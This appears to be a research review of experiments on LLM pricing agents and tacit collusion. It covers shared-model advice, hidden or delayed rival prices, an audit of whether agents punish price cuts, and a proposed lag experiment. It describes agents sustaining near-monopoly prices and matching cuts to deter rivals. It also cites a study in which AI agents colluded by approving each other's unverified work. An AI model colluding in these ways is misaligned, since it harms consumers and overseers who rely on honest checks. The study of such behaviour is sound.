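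The agents' notes don't suggest that concern about price wars explains the differences between models. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53% of periods and Claude's in only 4%, although Claude's own markets were much more profitable. DeepSeek may have written about price wars because it was already in them. Even so, Claude evidently reached near-monopoly profits while expressing little concern about retaliation in its notes. These were small models with minimal reasoning, and stronger ones may think further ahead.

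### Habits, round numbers and shared advice

Opening at 3.00 is an example of a model defaulting to a natural-looking price. Tran and Yu tested for such habits by multiplying every amount of money by 10. This leaves the market unchanged, so a seller that sets prices based on the market should charge ten times as much and keep the same price index. Instead, the index of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 1.86 to 0.98.

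An even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself and learned to charge its cost plus 0.50. At a cost of 1, its price is 1.50, very close to the Nash price. At a cost of 10, its price is 10.50, far below the Nash price of 14.73, and the price index falls to −0.94. If the experiment had instead halved every amount from the first case, making the cost 0.50, the same 0.50 markup would have given a price index of about 1.17, which looks like full collusion. A seller that follows such a rule doesn't use its rival's prices, so a delay in seeing them can't affect it.

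Sellers can also end up with high prices because they take advice from the same model. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, present a theory of how this could happen. Two sellers each choose a high or a low price. Each earns 2r if both choose high and 2 if both choose low, where r is between 1 and 2. If they choose differently, the low-priced seller earns 2 + r and the other earns r. A seller therefore earns more by choosing the low price, whatever its rival does.

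In each round, the shared model favours high prices with probability θ and low prices otherwise. It advises each seller separately, and each recommendation matches the price level the model favours that round with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. The sellers follow the recommendations. From time to time, the provider retrains the model on the results, raising θ if high prices earned more on average than low ones.

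Suppose r = 1.5, θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85. When the model advises a seller to charge the high price, there is a 74.5% chance that it has given the rival the same advice, and the seller earns 2.62 on average. A seller advised to charge the low price earns only 2.38 on average, because its rival is probably charging the low price too. High prices therefore appear more profitable because the sellers tend to charge them at the same time, and retraining makes the model recommend them more often, even though any seller could earn more by ignoring that advice and undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso give a similar explanation for high prices in Q-learning, where sellers that learn together make correlated errors.

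High prices can persist in this theory only if output fidelity is above the threshold

ρ = [ 1 + √((2 − r) / r) ] / 2

which is 0.789 when r = 1.5. Below it, repeated retraining always leads to low prices. Above it, the result depends on the model's initial leaning. At ρ = 0.85, with plenty of data for each retraining, a model that starts with θ above 0.154 ends up at 0.846, and one that starts lower ends up at 0. Firms that reduce the randomness in a model's output to get consistent advice raise ρ, and so make high prices more likely.

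Infrequent retraining can also favor high prices. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations for each of several retraining intervals, using a model that started at θ = 0.5. Prices ended up high in 15% of runs when the provider retrained after every round, 70% when it waited 4 rounds, 95% at 16 rounds and 100% at 64. Retraining on more data causes fewer accidental shifts, so the model's initial leaning determines the result more reliably. If the model started below θ = 0.154, waiting longer would make low prices more certain.

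A delay between the provider's model updates can thus raise prices without any threat of punishment. A lag in observing rivals' prices would make no difference here, because the sellers don't respond to each other's prices.

The theory's weakest assumption is that the model leans the same way for both sellers in a given round. Separate calls to a model use the same weights but sample their outputs independently, so a shared leaning that changes from round to round would need a shared cause, such as the same market news in both prompts. Retraining also can't explain the results of Fish and colleagues, because the providers did not use their queries for training.

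The four-seller experiment supports a simpler version of the idea, since sharing a model led every Gemini seller to open at the same price. But sharing a model didn't guarantee high profits, as the GPT markets show, and it wasn't necessary for them, since combining Gemini and Claude sellers produced the highest profits.

### What the differences from Q-learning suggest about delay

| | Q-learning seller | LLM pricing agent |
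|---|---|---|
| Periods before prices settle | About 850,000 on average | Often about 30, though some models never settle |
| Past prices available | One pair | Usually 20 to 100 periods |
| Initial knowledge of price wars | None | Whatever the training text conveyed |
| What changes during play | Values in the table | History and notes in the prompt |
| Weight on future profit | A number, δ | Usually a phrase such as "in the long run" |

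The figures for Q-learning come from Calvano and colleagues' standard experiment, and the 30-period figure comes from the four-seller markets. Cao and Hu cite Fish and colleagues as showing that GPT-4 reaches collusive prices within 100 periods, but the 100-period figure comes from the test with a single seller.

LLM agents settle so quickly that a lag that is short compared with the whole run can cover much of the time when prices are still moving. With k = 5, an agent would set its first six prices before seeing any of its rivals'. Claude and Gemini sellers open above the monopoly price and lower their prices in response to cheaper rivals, so delayed data should slow the decline. If they stop adjusting after roughly 30 periods even with the lag, their final prices would be higher than without it. The lag condition implies lower final prices or no change. If the sellers instead keep adjusting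 until prices look stable, the lag may only make prices take longer to fall.

An LLM agent's long memory avoids the problem that a lag creates for Q-learning. With 15 possible prices, a lag of five periods makes the Q-table about 760,000 times as large, but it removes only five of the rival's prices from an LLM agent's 100-period history. The model still needs to notice that those prices are missing, which would be obvious if their cells were blank. If the program instead moved the rival's prices down five rows without marking the change, each row would pair the agent's sales with the rival's price from five periods earlier. After a rival's price cut, the agent's sales would drop while the rival still appeared to charge the old price. A capable model might infer the price cut, but it might also conclude that demand was weak. GPT-4's poor results without its notes are a reason not to assume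 that a model will make the right inference just because the data allow it.

Because LLM agents have prior knowledge of price wars, delayed feedback could weaken deterrence less than it does for Q-learning sellers. Unlike a Q-learning seller, an LLM agent can decide against a price cut to avoid a price war even if it has never experienced one. A longer lag will weaken this deterrent only if the model considers how soon its rival could respond, which the standard instructions don't ask it to do. Tran and Yu found that most agents that write about price wars never wage them, so a model could also be deterred by retaliation that its rival would never carry out, even if the rival saw the cut immediately.

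Finally, an LLM agent's weights stay fixed during play, so it learns about a particular market only from the history and its notes. Once it stops trying new prices, it gets no evidence that rivals would now take longer to respond to a price cut. In a purchasing task reported by Fish and colleagues, the reasoning model o3-mini concluded after only seven attempts that it had found the best result, and finished with a score of 18%. Q-learning sellers have the same problem once they stop exploring, but retraining them takes many periods, whereas one sentence in an LLM agent's plans was enough to change its next price. Telling an LLM agent about a lag could therefore affect its price more than the lag itself. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need to compare agents that face the lag and are told about it, agents that face it without being told, and agents that are told about a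 lag that doesn't exist.

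## Restricting or delaying what LLM pricing agents see

No published experiment appears to have delayed LLM sellers' view of their rivals' prices by several periods. Tadigotla varied the age of rivals' prices, but only for Q-learning sellers. Bichler and colleagues suggest that online platforms could give pricing agents "lagged, aggregated or summary-based market feedback", but they tested summaries, not lags. The evidence on delay in LLM agents is therefore indirect and comes from experiments that hide rivals' prices, average them over time or make agents change their own prices less often.

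There is little evidence on noisy information either. In Fish and colleagues' test with random demand, the agents still saw every rival's price, so the noise couldn't hide a price cut. Tran and Yu cite research on Q-learning traders in which collusion was sustained by the threat of punishment when there was little noise and by a learning bias when there was more. If LLM agents behave similarly, prices could stay high even when noise makes the threat of punishment ineffective.

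### When one seller can't see the other's prices

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues placed two LLM sellers in the standard logit market. Both ran on an open 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The prompt gave each seller a discount factor of 0.95 and up to 100 periods of history. A run ended once the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive periods, or after 1,000 periods. Each condition had ten runs.

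When both sellers saw each other's past prices, the average price was 1.80, which is 22% above the Nash price (0.73 on the price index). When one seller saw only its own prices, sales and profits, the average fell to 1.58, which is 7% above the Nash price (0.23 on the index). The fall is far larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation below 0.03 in both conditions.

Hiding prices from one seller also makes the two sellers unequal, which might lower prices by itself. Keppo and colleagues' other pairings help check whether it does.

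| Difference between the two sellers | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| Model size (32 or 14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| Patience (δ of 0.95 or 0) | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| Access to the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| LLM or Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| LLM or Q-learning seller that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 0.07 |

The last two rows give the lower of the two prices in period 1,000, because those pairs' prices never settled. A difference in model size barely lowered prices, so inequality between the sellers alone doesn't explain the fall. Taking price data away from one seller lowered prices more than telling one seller to care only about immediate profit. Keppo and colleagues didn't test a pair in which neither seller had price data, which would have separated the effect of missing information from that of unequal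 information.

In the run described in detail, the seller without price data chose 1.60 in period 2 and stayed there. The informed seller tried 1.65 in period 7, but its rival did not respond. By period 41 the informed seller was testing 1.55, where it eventually settled, and it later remarked that its rival's steady price made slight undercutting worthwhile. Against a rival that always charges 1.60, the price that maximises current profit is about 1.53, so the informed seller's final price was close to what an ordinary competitor would charge. These prices could persist without the threat of punishment.

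GPT-5-mini, a newer model, gave a different result. Over five runs per condition, the average price was 2.31 when both sellers had price data and 2.09 when one didn't. Keppo and colleagues count this as the same pattern, since prices fell from 57% to 42% above the Nash price. But both averages are above the monopoly price of 1.92. If both sellers charged the average price, their profit index would be about 0.14 with full data and 0.83 when one seller lacked it. Hiding price data from one seller therefore probably moved this model's sellers closer to the joint profit of a cartel.

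### Price cuts that rivals miss and price cuts they see late

Keppo and colleagues' prediction that hiding prices would weaken collusion came from a model in which a seller may fail to notice a price cut. Suppose that the rival notices a cut with probability s in each period, and that both sellers charge the Nash price forever once it does. There are no false alarms, and both sellers know when the rival has noticed. As before, πC is the profit from keeping the high price, πD the profit from undercutting it and πN the profit at the Nash price. Undercutting doesn't pay if

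δ ≥ (πD − πC) / [ (πD − πC) + s × (πC − πN) ]

In Keppo and colleagues' version, sellers can only cut to the Nash price. The same formula works for the most profitable cut, which is from 1.92 to 1.66 in the logit market. With this cut, sellers need a δ of at least 0.39 if the rival notices every cut, 0.56 if it notices half and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. If the rival never notices, no seller is patient enough.

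By this measure, missing half of all price cuts harms collusion less than seeing every cut one period late, which raises the required δ to 0.63. With δ = 0.95, collusion survives if the rival notices at least 3.4% of cuts. At that rate, a seller that undercut in every period would go unpunished for 29 periods on average, compared with a limit of 18 periods when the lag is fixed. The average can be longer because the rival sometimes notices at once, and early punishment costs the seller most.

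The two problems also give sellers different incentives to cut prices. If the rival sees every cut late, the first cut makes a price war certain, so the seller may as well keep its price low until the war starts. If the rival might miss the cut, each further period of undercutting risks detection again, and a seller that hasn't been caught can return to the high price without consequences. A lag also eventually gives an LLM agent a complete record of its rival's prices, which it can match with its own earlier sales to work out what happened. An agent that never gets those prices has only its own sales data.

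In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a seller's own sales were quite informative about its rival's price, because demand was steady. For a seller that stayed at 1.60, a cut by the rival from 1.60 to 1.55 would have reduced sales by about 9%. The agents didn't know that demand was steady, and the one without price data doesn't seem to have worked it out. The experiment therefore shows more about a model that didn't look for price cuts in its sales figures than about sellers that can't detect them. Late price data could cause the same problem if the model waits for the prices and ignores the earlier drop in its sales.

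### Agents that read summaries and reprice less often

Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The every-period agent closely follows Fish and colleagues' design, including the full record of the last 100 periods. The block agents decide only every 25 or 50 periods and aren't shown the rival's price. For each price they have recently charged, they get one line showing how often they charged it and the average sales and profit. They then assign probabilities to 21 possible prices, and the program uses these probabilities to draw a price.

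The two designs led to very different prices in a market where the cheaper seller serves every customer. Each unit costs 0.10 to supply, and customers pay at most 0.36. The lower of the two sellers' prices averaged 0.32 for pairs of every-period agents and 0.11 for pairs of block agents. With the 21 prices available, any price up to 0.126 is competitive. But the designs differ in at least four ways, and the 25-period block agents also had more neutral instructions.

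Bichler and colleagues started with a pair of every-period agents in the logit market and changed the agents' design step by step to find out which differences mattered. They ran each version five times, with 300 decisions per agent in each run, and calculated the price index over the last 100 periods.

| Version | Price index |
|---|---|
| Every-period agents, unchanged | 0.97 |
| Price chosen from a grid | 1.09 |
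| Probabilities over a grid | 1.07 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 |
| History summarised | 0.53 |
| Rival's price hidden, history summarised | 0.31 |
| The same, with probabilities over a grid | 0.24 |
| The same, deciding every 50 periods | 0.14 |
| Price chosen from a grid every 50 periods, full history | 1.00 |
| Probabilities over a grid every 50 periods, full history | 1.04 |
| Price chosen from a grid, history of only 5 periods | 1.13 |

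Values slightly above 1 partly reflect the benchmarks that Bichler and colleagues chose for the grid. Having the agents name probabilities instead of a price didn't lower prices. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each reduced the index by a little over 40%, and together they reduced it by about two thirds.

With the rival's price hidden, the index varied widely, from about 0.25 to 0.93 across the five runs, while the unchanged agents ranged from 0.92 to 1.01. Bichler and colleagues treat a change as reliable only if every run scores below the lowest run of the unchanged agents. Summarising the history met this test, but hiding the rival's price failed it because at least one pair scored as high as some unchanged pairs.

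A summary lowers prices as much as hiding the rival's price does, even though the summary still includes that price. It gives only the rival's average price for each price that the agent itself charged, which can hide a brief cut. The agent also couldn't tell whether its rival had cut before or after the agent changed its own price. Average prices also undermined high prices among Conjeaud and colleagues' Q-learning sellers, so averaging is the only restriction on price data that has clearly lowered prices for both LLM and Q-learning agents. Unlike averaging, a lag preserves the size and order of past changes.

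Length of memory seems to matter much less. Agents that could read only the last five periods still charged about the monopoly price, which suggests that they rely mainly on recent prices. A lag removes the newest prices and leaves the old ones, so this result doesn't show that agents would still charge that much under a lag.

### What the agents write about

The restrictions also changed what the agents wrote in their notes. Bichler and colleagues searched the notes for phrases about the rival, such as mentions of retaliation, price wars or undercutting, and for phrases about the agent's own results, such as prices that had sold well or badly. When they checked 66 matches by hand, 58 fitted the assigned category. The method counts phrases, so it can't establish why an agent set a given price.

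In the logit market, 98% of the unchanged agents' notes referred to the rival in one of these ways, and 26% mentioned price wars. When agents received summaries without rival prices, only 3% to 6% of their notes referred to the rival, and none mentioned a price war. The share of notes discussing the agent's own results rose from 55% to about 70%. This increase was larger in the market where the cheaper seller serves everyone, from 21% for the every-period agents to 98% for the 25-period agents.

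Hiding rivals' prices might lower what agents charge in two ways. An agent that can't see its rival's price can't respond to a cut, and it may also stop considering that the rival could retaliate. Fish and colleagues found that inserting a sentence about avoiding price wars raised GPT-4's next price slightly, so an agent that stopped thinking about price wars could charge less even if nothing else changed.

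The separate treatments suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. When Bichler and colleagues hid only the rival's price, 45% of notes still referred to the rival. When they only summarised the history, 82% did. The price index was nearly the same in both treatments, at 0.56 and 0.53. Agents with summaries kept writing about their rivals but still charged much less, so they probably lost more than the habit of thinking about them, such as the ability to see how a rival responded to a particular price.

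A lag would leave the rival's older prices in the prompt, so the agent would probably keep thinking about its rival and lose only the most recent information. An experimenter could separate the effect of thinking about a rival from the effect of having accurate information about it by showing agents rival prices copied from a different run. These would remind the agents of the rival without revealing its current behavior. If prices stayed high, thinking about a rival would be enough to sustain them. If prices fell as far as they do when the rival's price is hidden, the agents would need accurate information about the rival to keep them high.

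### Repricing only every 50 periods

The only form of delay that researchers have tested by itself in LLM agents is the reaction lag created by deciding every 50 periods. It had no visible effect when agents kept the full history and saw the rival's price. When agents named a price, the index was 1.00 with the lag and 1.09 when they decided every period. When they named probabilities, it was 1.04 with the lag and 1.07 without it.

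Bichler and colleagues warn that these figures rest on little evidence, since the last 100 periods contain only two decisions. But they also report that these agents repeated the same choice in all of their last 50 decisions, or 2,500 periods, so the high prices were very stable within each run. The larger uncertainty comes from having only five runs of each version.

A price cut in this setting goes unanswered for 50 periods. By the lag condition, sellers would need a δ of at least 0.98 per period to sustain the monopoly price, so sellers with δ = 0.95 couldn't do it. The result doesn't contradict the theory, because the prompt asks for long-run profit and gives no discount factor, so the agents may be very patient. They may also treat each decision, rather than each period, as one step. Both sellers decide at the same moments, and each sees the other's current price before deciding again,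 so the game measured in decisions is the same as before and has no delay.

An observation lag would differ from a slow response, even if a price cut went unanswered for just as long. The agent would keep making decisions using outdated price data, so each decision could respond to a price its rival had already changed. The 50-period result therefore suggests that LLM agents can keep prices high when responses are slow, but not that they can do so when their price data are old.

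Slow repricing also doesn't seem to disadvantage an LLM agent much against simpler algorithms. In single runs against Exp3, which learns only from its own profits, an agent that decided every period earned 63% of the sellers' combined profit over 300 periods, and one that decided every 25 periods, but still saw Exp3's prices, earned 62% over 2,000. With ten runs per opponent, the 25-period agent earned 71% to 72% against four standard learning algorithms, mostly by charging less than they did. Those algorithms need at least tens of thousands of periods to settle, so an agent that reconsiders every 25 periods is still fast by comparison. A firm might therefore choose a slow agent to save money, and the effect on prices would then depend on what else the firm changed. In the table above, adding slow repricing to summaries and hidden prices lowered the index only from 0.24 to 0.14, although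 the slower agents' summaries also covered a longer history.

### What hidden prices suggest about late ones

Hiding a rival's price is like imposing an observation lag that never ends. If prices fell steadily as the lag grew, the price index for Bichler and colleagues' agents would lie between 0.97, its value with no lag, and 0.56, its value with prices hidden. A short lag would probably leave the index near 0.97, because the unchanged agents repeated the same price in 92% of their last 50 decisions, and a delayed observation of a constant price is still accurate. A lag would matter mainly during the first few dozen periods, while agents are still looking for a price, and after a seller departs from its usual price.

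This range isn't a firm limit, because an old price can be worse than none. An agent without price data may check its own sales for signs of what its rival is doing, but an agent that mistakes an outdated price for the current one has a reason not to. The effect of hiding prices also varies too much between models to give a general figure. When one seller was uninformed, the index was 0.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and about 1.36 for GPT-5-mini.

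The rival's design matters too. In the market where the cheaper seller serves everyone, Bichler and colleagues paired an every-period agent with one that read summaries and named probabilities in every period. When the second agent couldn't see its rival's price, the lower of the two prices still averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, far above the competitive level. The every-period agent kept returning to high prices, and the second agent learned from its own sales that it could charge more, earning 71% of the combined profit. Keppo and colleagues' uninformed seller, by contrast, stayed at 1.60 and let its rival undercut it. Bichler and colleagues ran each mixed pairing only once, and repeating one of them with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reversed which seller earned more.

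When both agents in that pairing could see prices, the every-period agent charged the maximum of 0.36 throughout the last 100 periods. The other agent undercut it by one step of the price grid in about a third of those periods and took every customer each time. The every-period agent saw each cut before setting its next price and never responded, so seeing the cuts five periods late would not have changed its prices.

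Other results suggest that the same kind of agent does take into account whether its rival responds. In the logit market, Bichler and colleagues paired it with a seller that always charged about the monopoly price. The agent's price index averaged 0.44 over three runs, which corresponds to a price of about 1.67, close to the most profitable price against such a rival (1.66). Against another copy of itself, its index was 1.11. The agent seems to have undercut the rival that never retaliated but kept its price high against one that might.

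With an observation lag, every rival looks unresponsive for the first few periods after a price cut. If the lag is five periods, an agent that tests a lower price for three periods will see higher profits and no retaliation. It may decide to keep the lower price before its rival has seen the cut. LLM agents often settle on a price after very little testing, so a short lag could lower their prices even when a patient seller would have no reason to cut.

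## Testing whether LLM pricing agents punish price cuts

Late price data can weaken the threat of punishment only if the agents punish price cuts, and their prices don't show whether they do. Tran and Yu trained one small language model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged 2.00, twice their cost, and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. But when a seller cut its price by 10%, the model trained against the copier ignored the cut, while the model trained against the undercutter matched it in full.

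Statistics on everyday price changes don't settle whether agents punish price cuts either. Both Fish and colleagues and Garra estimated how closely an agent's price follows its rival's previous price, but this can't be estimated if both sellers always charge 2.00. When prices do move, the estimates can mislead. Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, that future profit didn't count, which removed any reason to punish. Its price still moved by 0.21 for each unit change in its rival's price, about twice the 0.10 that had seemed to suggest GPT-4 was punishing price cuts.

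### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu's audit, published in October 2026, adapts the forced price cuts that Calvano and colleagues used on Q-learning sellers. LLM output is partly random, so two runs of the same market can diverge even if nobody cuts a price. The audit therefore compares two copies of one market.

A program copies a running market, including each agent's price history and notes. In the copy, one agent writes its note as usual, but the program replaces its chosen price with a lower one for a single period. Both markets then run for several more periods with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a model's output. The agents should give identical answers in both markets until the cut changes their inputs. The program measures how much lower the rival's price is in the copy than in the original and divides this difference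 by the size of the cut.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the program cuts one seller's price by 10%, to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the duplicate and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, a response of 1. A competitor that maximises only its current profit would charge 1.54 in the duplicate and 1.62 in the original, a response of 0.43. This is the best-response baseline at these prices, near the top of the 0.29 to 0.44 range given earlier.

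The table shows how much a seller gains from the price cut if both sellers go back to 1.81 after the rival responds. The gain is the cutter's extra profit, with δ = 0.95, as a share of one period's Nash profit.

| Rival's next price | Response per unit of the cut | Cutter's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 0 | +0.18 |
| 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| 1.63 | 1 | −0.24 |

Even an ordinary competitor's response is enough to cancel the gain from a price cut, so an unprofitable cut is weak evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu therefore judge prompted models mainly by the size of the response.

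They also checked that the audit detects punishment when it exists. They told Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one period at the Nash price, which means lowering its price by 0.45 after a cut of about 0.26. As expected, the audit measured a response of 1.72 per unit. For comparison, they used models told to maximise only current profit, which have no reason to punish. They also compared copies of a trading market without intervening in either. Models run on their own computers gave the same answer in both copies 94–98% of the time, but a model accessed through OpenAI's servers did so only 23–45% of the time. This makes the results for OpenAI's commercial models noisier but shouldn't bias them.

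### One of nine prompted models punishes

Tran and Yu audited nine models that had not been trained in the market. Six open models used a short prompt with the last 30 periods of history, and three OpenAI models used Fish and colleagues' prompt. The table includes five of them, along with two agents that should punish price cuts. Some tests used a 10% cut, and others the cut that maximised the cutter's profit in that period.

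| Agent | Forced cut | Response per unit | Baseline | Punishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to punish | Most profitable | 1.72 | 0.29–0.44 | Yes |
| Q-learning | Most profitable | 1.30 | 0.29–0.44 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1.01 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | Most profitable | 0.51 | 0.29–0.44 | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10% | 0.42 | 0.40 | No |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10% | 0.23 | 0.41 | No |
| Qwen3-8B | Most profitable | 0.09 | 0.29–0.44 | No |

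Qwen3-32B's response to price cuts was slightly larger than the baseline, but it was almost the same (0.48) when the model was told that future profit didn't count, so the prospect of future profit doesn't explain it. The Q-learning sellers also lowered their prices by 1.26 per unit after a forced price increase, the pattern Epivent and Lambin objected to.

GPT-5.2 fully matched a 10% price cut and kept its price lower for several periods. When told to maximise only current profit, it responded by 0.45 for one period and then almost stopped responding. The interval for its response without that instruction is wide because there were only eight sessions, but even the most cautious calculation puts that response at 0.77 or more, about twice the baseline.

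One of these sessions had settled at a price of 1.81. Tran and Yu repeated the forced cut six times in that session, and the rival matched it every time. In five of the six tests, both sellers were back at 1.81 one period later. Tran and Yu then changed the instruction so that only current profit counted, but kept the agents' price history and written plans. The plans still included a rule to match price cuts, but the rival now lowered its price by only 0.40 for each unit of the cut, as an ordinary competitor would. The rival therefore seems to have matched the earlier cuts to increase its later profit. The test with the new instruction covered four cuts in one session, which Tran and Yu had chosen because its prices looked collusive.

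Punishment didn't guarantee high profits, because an agent can defend a price that is bad for both sellers. In another session, the sellers' plans included the same kind of matching rule, but their price was about 2.56, so far above the monopoly price that they earned only 61% of the Nash profit.

The evidence on prompted models is still limited. GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model in the pricing test, and Tran and Yu tested the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only in a trading market. They didn't test other companies' most capable models, and most of the open models were small or mid-sized. The forced cuts also lasted only one period, so an agent that responds only to a longer run of low prices would appear not to punish.

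### What small models learn from different rivals

To see where punishment might come from, Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B in games of 16 periods. Their main method compares the later profits from different answers in similar games and makes the more profitable answers more likely. The rival the model trained against largely determined what it learned.

In self-play, the agent learned the fixed 0.50 markup described earlier and did not react at all to a forced 10% price cut. Its copies never systematically undercut each other, so training gave it no incentive to learn a response.

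When the model cut its price against the copying rival, it won customers for one period, and then the rival copied the low price. The model therefore learned to keep its price high. But this rival never cut its price first, so the model had no practice in responding to cuts. When the model was paired with a copy of itself, it did not respond to a 10% cut, so the cut went unpunished and earned the cutter an extra 39% of one period's Nash profit.

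The undercutting rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% in about half of all periods. The model could stop the cuts for ten periods by starting a costly price war, which meant charging at least 0.1 less than both the Nash price and the rival's latest reduced price. The model would have earned about 5% more over a game by fighting price wars than by matching the cuts, but it learned to match them. It tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses, so training had few examples to reinforce.

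Matching price cuts was still sometimes enough to protect high prices when two copies played each other: in four of nine training runs, the copies kept a high price and a 10% cut lost money. The protection was weak because the usual price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price. In the runs where Tran and Yu tested several sizes of cut, a 5% cut was profitable even though the rival matched it, but a 20% cut was not.

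When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a price cut with a price war, the model learned to start price wars in all four runs. But in three of them, it did so mostly in situations like the ones in training, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a game. An agent that punishes price cuts in one test may therefore not do so from a different starting price or later in a session. A lag also changes the situation, so a test without a lag may not predict how the model behaves with one.

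Q-learning sellers show the reverse of what the model learned from the copying rival. They lower their prices after a rival's cut, but the threat of punishment from an unfamiliar rival doesn't deter them from cutting first. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired 2,048 trained Q-learning sellers with a scripted rival that charged a high price until the first cut and the Nash price forever after. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut it. Similarly, when they paired sellers from different training runs, with learning switched off, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Experiments on delay should therefore measure separately whether a seller punishes and whether it avoids cuts that its rival would punish.

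### Written talk of price wars

Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes wrote about avoiding price wars, but such text doesn't reliably indicate how an agent will respond to a price cut. Tran and Yu found mentions of price wars or retaliation in 46% of GPT-5.2's responses. When the model was told that only current profit counted, that figure fell to 2% and its behavior changed as well.

In other models, mentions of punishment didn't match pricing behavior. With reasoning mode on, about 15% of Qwen3-8B's responses mentioned price wars or retaliation, but the model followed price cuts no further than an ordinary competitor would. The version told to punish never used these terms in ordinary play, but it punished every cut that the audit forced.

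Specific rules in an agent's plans are somewhat more informative. Nine of GPT-5.2's 16 final plans included a rule to match a lower price from the rival, at least within some range. So did six of gpt-oss-20b's 40 plans, although that model didn't match cuts in the audit. Its matching rules mostly applied to prices near the Nash level, where matching is close to ordinary competition.

GPT-5.2's rules could also fail when price data arrives late. Under one plan, if the competitor lowers its price compared with the last round, the seller should "match the cut immediately next round". This rule depends on the newest price in the prompt being from the last round. If that price is several periods old, the seller may match a price that its competitor no longer charges.

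### Adding a lag to the audit

The proposed experiment would repeat the audit with observation lags of 0, 1, 5 and 20 periods. The effect may not grow steadily with the lag, so testing only a short and a very long lag could miss it. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, a 2026 study of a continuous prisoner's dilemma, found that mutual cooperation between two agents first fell and then recovered as the delay grew.

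Two copies of the same model would play the standard logit market. The prompt would state a discount factor of 0.95, as in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, so that the lag condition gives a definite prediction. At that value, sellers could sustain the monopoly price with the three shorter lags, but not with a lag of 20.

Each prompt would include the agent's own results for the last 100 periods and a separate list of 100 prices from its rival. With no lag, the list would end at the previous period. With a lag of five periods, it would start and end five periods earlier. Every agent would therefore see the same number of rival prices, and only the age of those prices would change.

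The experiment would also vary what the agents know about the age of the prices they see. Some would get an undated list, some a list with period numbers, and some the numbered list plus a sentence saying that each seller sees the other's prices k periods late. The version without a lag needs an equivalent sentence, because mentioning how sellers watch each other might change what they charge. Another group would be told there was a five-period lag when there was none, to measure the effect of the statement alone.

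Research on other tasks suggests that these differences could matter. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) cites evidence that agents misjudge when enough time has passed to look for new information. The wording could follow *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), which used the same basic request on different dates but varied how the agent learned the date. In one version the agent had to check a clock, and in another the request included the time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) instead attached a date and time to every message, which is closest to the numbered price list.

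Half of the markets would have the lag from the start, to test whether high prices can develop with late data. The other half would run without a lag until prices settled, then continue from the same saved point at each of the four lags. This would test whether existing high prices survive late data, and the shared starting point would remove much of the variation between sessions.

Agents in the settled markets would also have notes written before the lag began. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of LLM agents colluded by approving each other's unverified work. Many continued after learning that the reward for it had ended, but erasing their memory stopped the collusion in every saved history. The pricing experiment should therefore run the settled markets with and without the notes. If prices stay high only with the notes, the agents are probably following old plans without accounting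 for the lag.

Once prices have been steady for a while, the program would copy each market and make one seller cut its price by 10%. In one copy the cut would last one period, for comparison with Tran and Yu's results. In another it would last k + 1 periods, until the rival could first respond. The program would follow both sellers for at least k + 1 periods after the cut begins, and preferably about ten more, because a price war can last several periods.

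Delaying the data for only one seller would separate two effects of the lag. Experimenters could force its rival to cut prices and see whether the seller with late data still punishes the cuts. They could also let the rival set its own prices and see whether it starts to undercut once it knows that a response will take longer.

Researchers could apply the same forced cuts to Q-learning sellers trained at each lag. The response per unit means the same thing for both kinds of agent, so comparing it would be more direct than comparing average prices.

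### What each explanation predicts

| Why prices are high | Response to a forced cut | Prices as the lag grows | Effect of dating the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Above the baseline, but k periods later than without a lag | Steady until cuts become profitable, then lower | May help sellers realise that a cut would pay |
| Habit or anchoring | None at any lag | Almost unchanged | Little or none |

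Agents could also mistake old prices for current ones, regardless of what kept prices high at first. They would then respond to cuts that had already ended and start price wars that no cut had provoked, so prices could fall or become unstable even at short lags. Labeling each price with its date should prevent much of this.

If the agents punish, the experimenter can use their behavior without a lag to predict when prices should start to fall. Suppose a one-period cut earns an extra G, and the cutter loses L when its rival matches it. The cut becomes profitable when

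δ^(k+1) < G / L

For the GPT-5.2 sellers charging 1.81, G is about 0.18 and L about 0.44, both as shares of a period's Nash profit. With δ = 0.95, a price cut would become profitable only once the lag reached 17 periods. If these sellers respond to incentives, their price should hold at lags of 1 and 5 and fall at a lag of 20.

The small models that match cuts from 2.00 deter cuts much less strongly. For them, G is 0.395 and L is 0.434, so a lag of just one period makes a 10% cut slightly profitable. Prices could therefore fall at a short lag even if the models punish cuts, provided the punishment was only just strong enough to deter cuts without a lag.

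Prices may also stay high after cuts become profitable if the agents never discover that they are. Comparing agents that know about the lag with agents that don't would test this. If prices fall at a lag of 20 only when the agents know about it, the agents respond to the incentive once they understand it.

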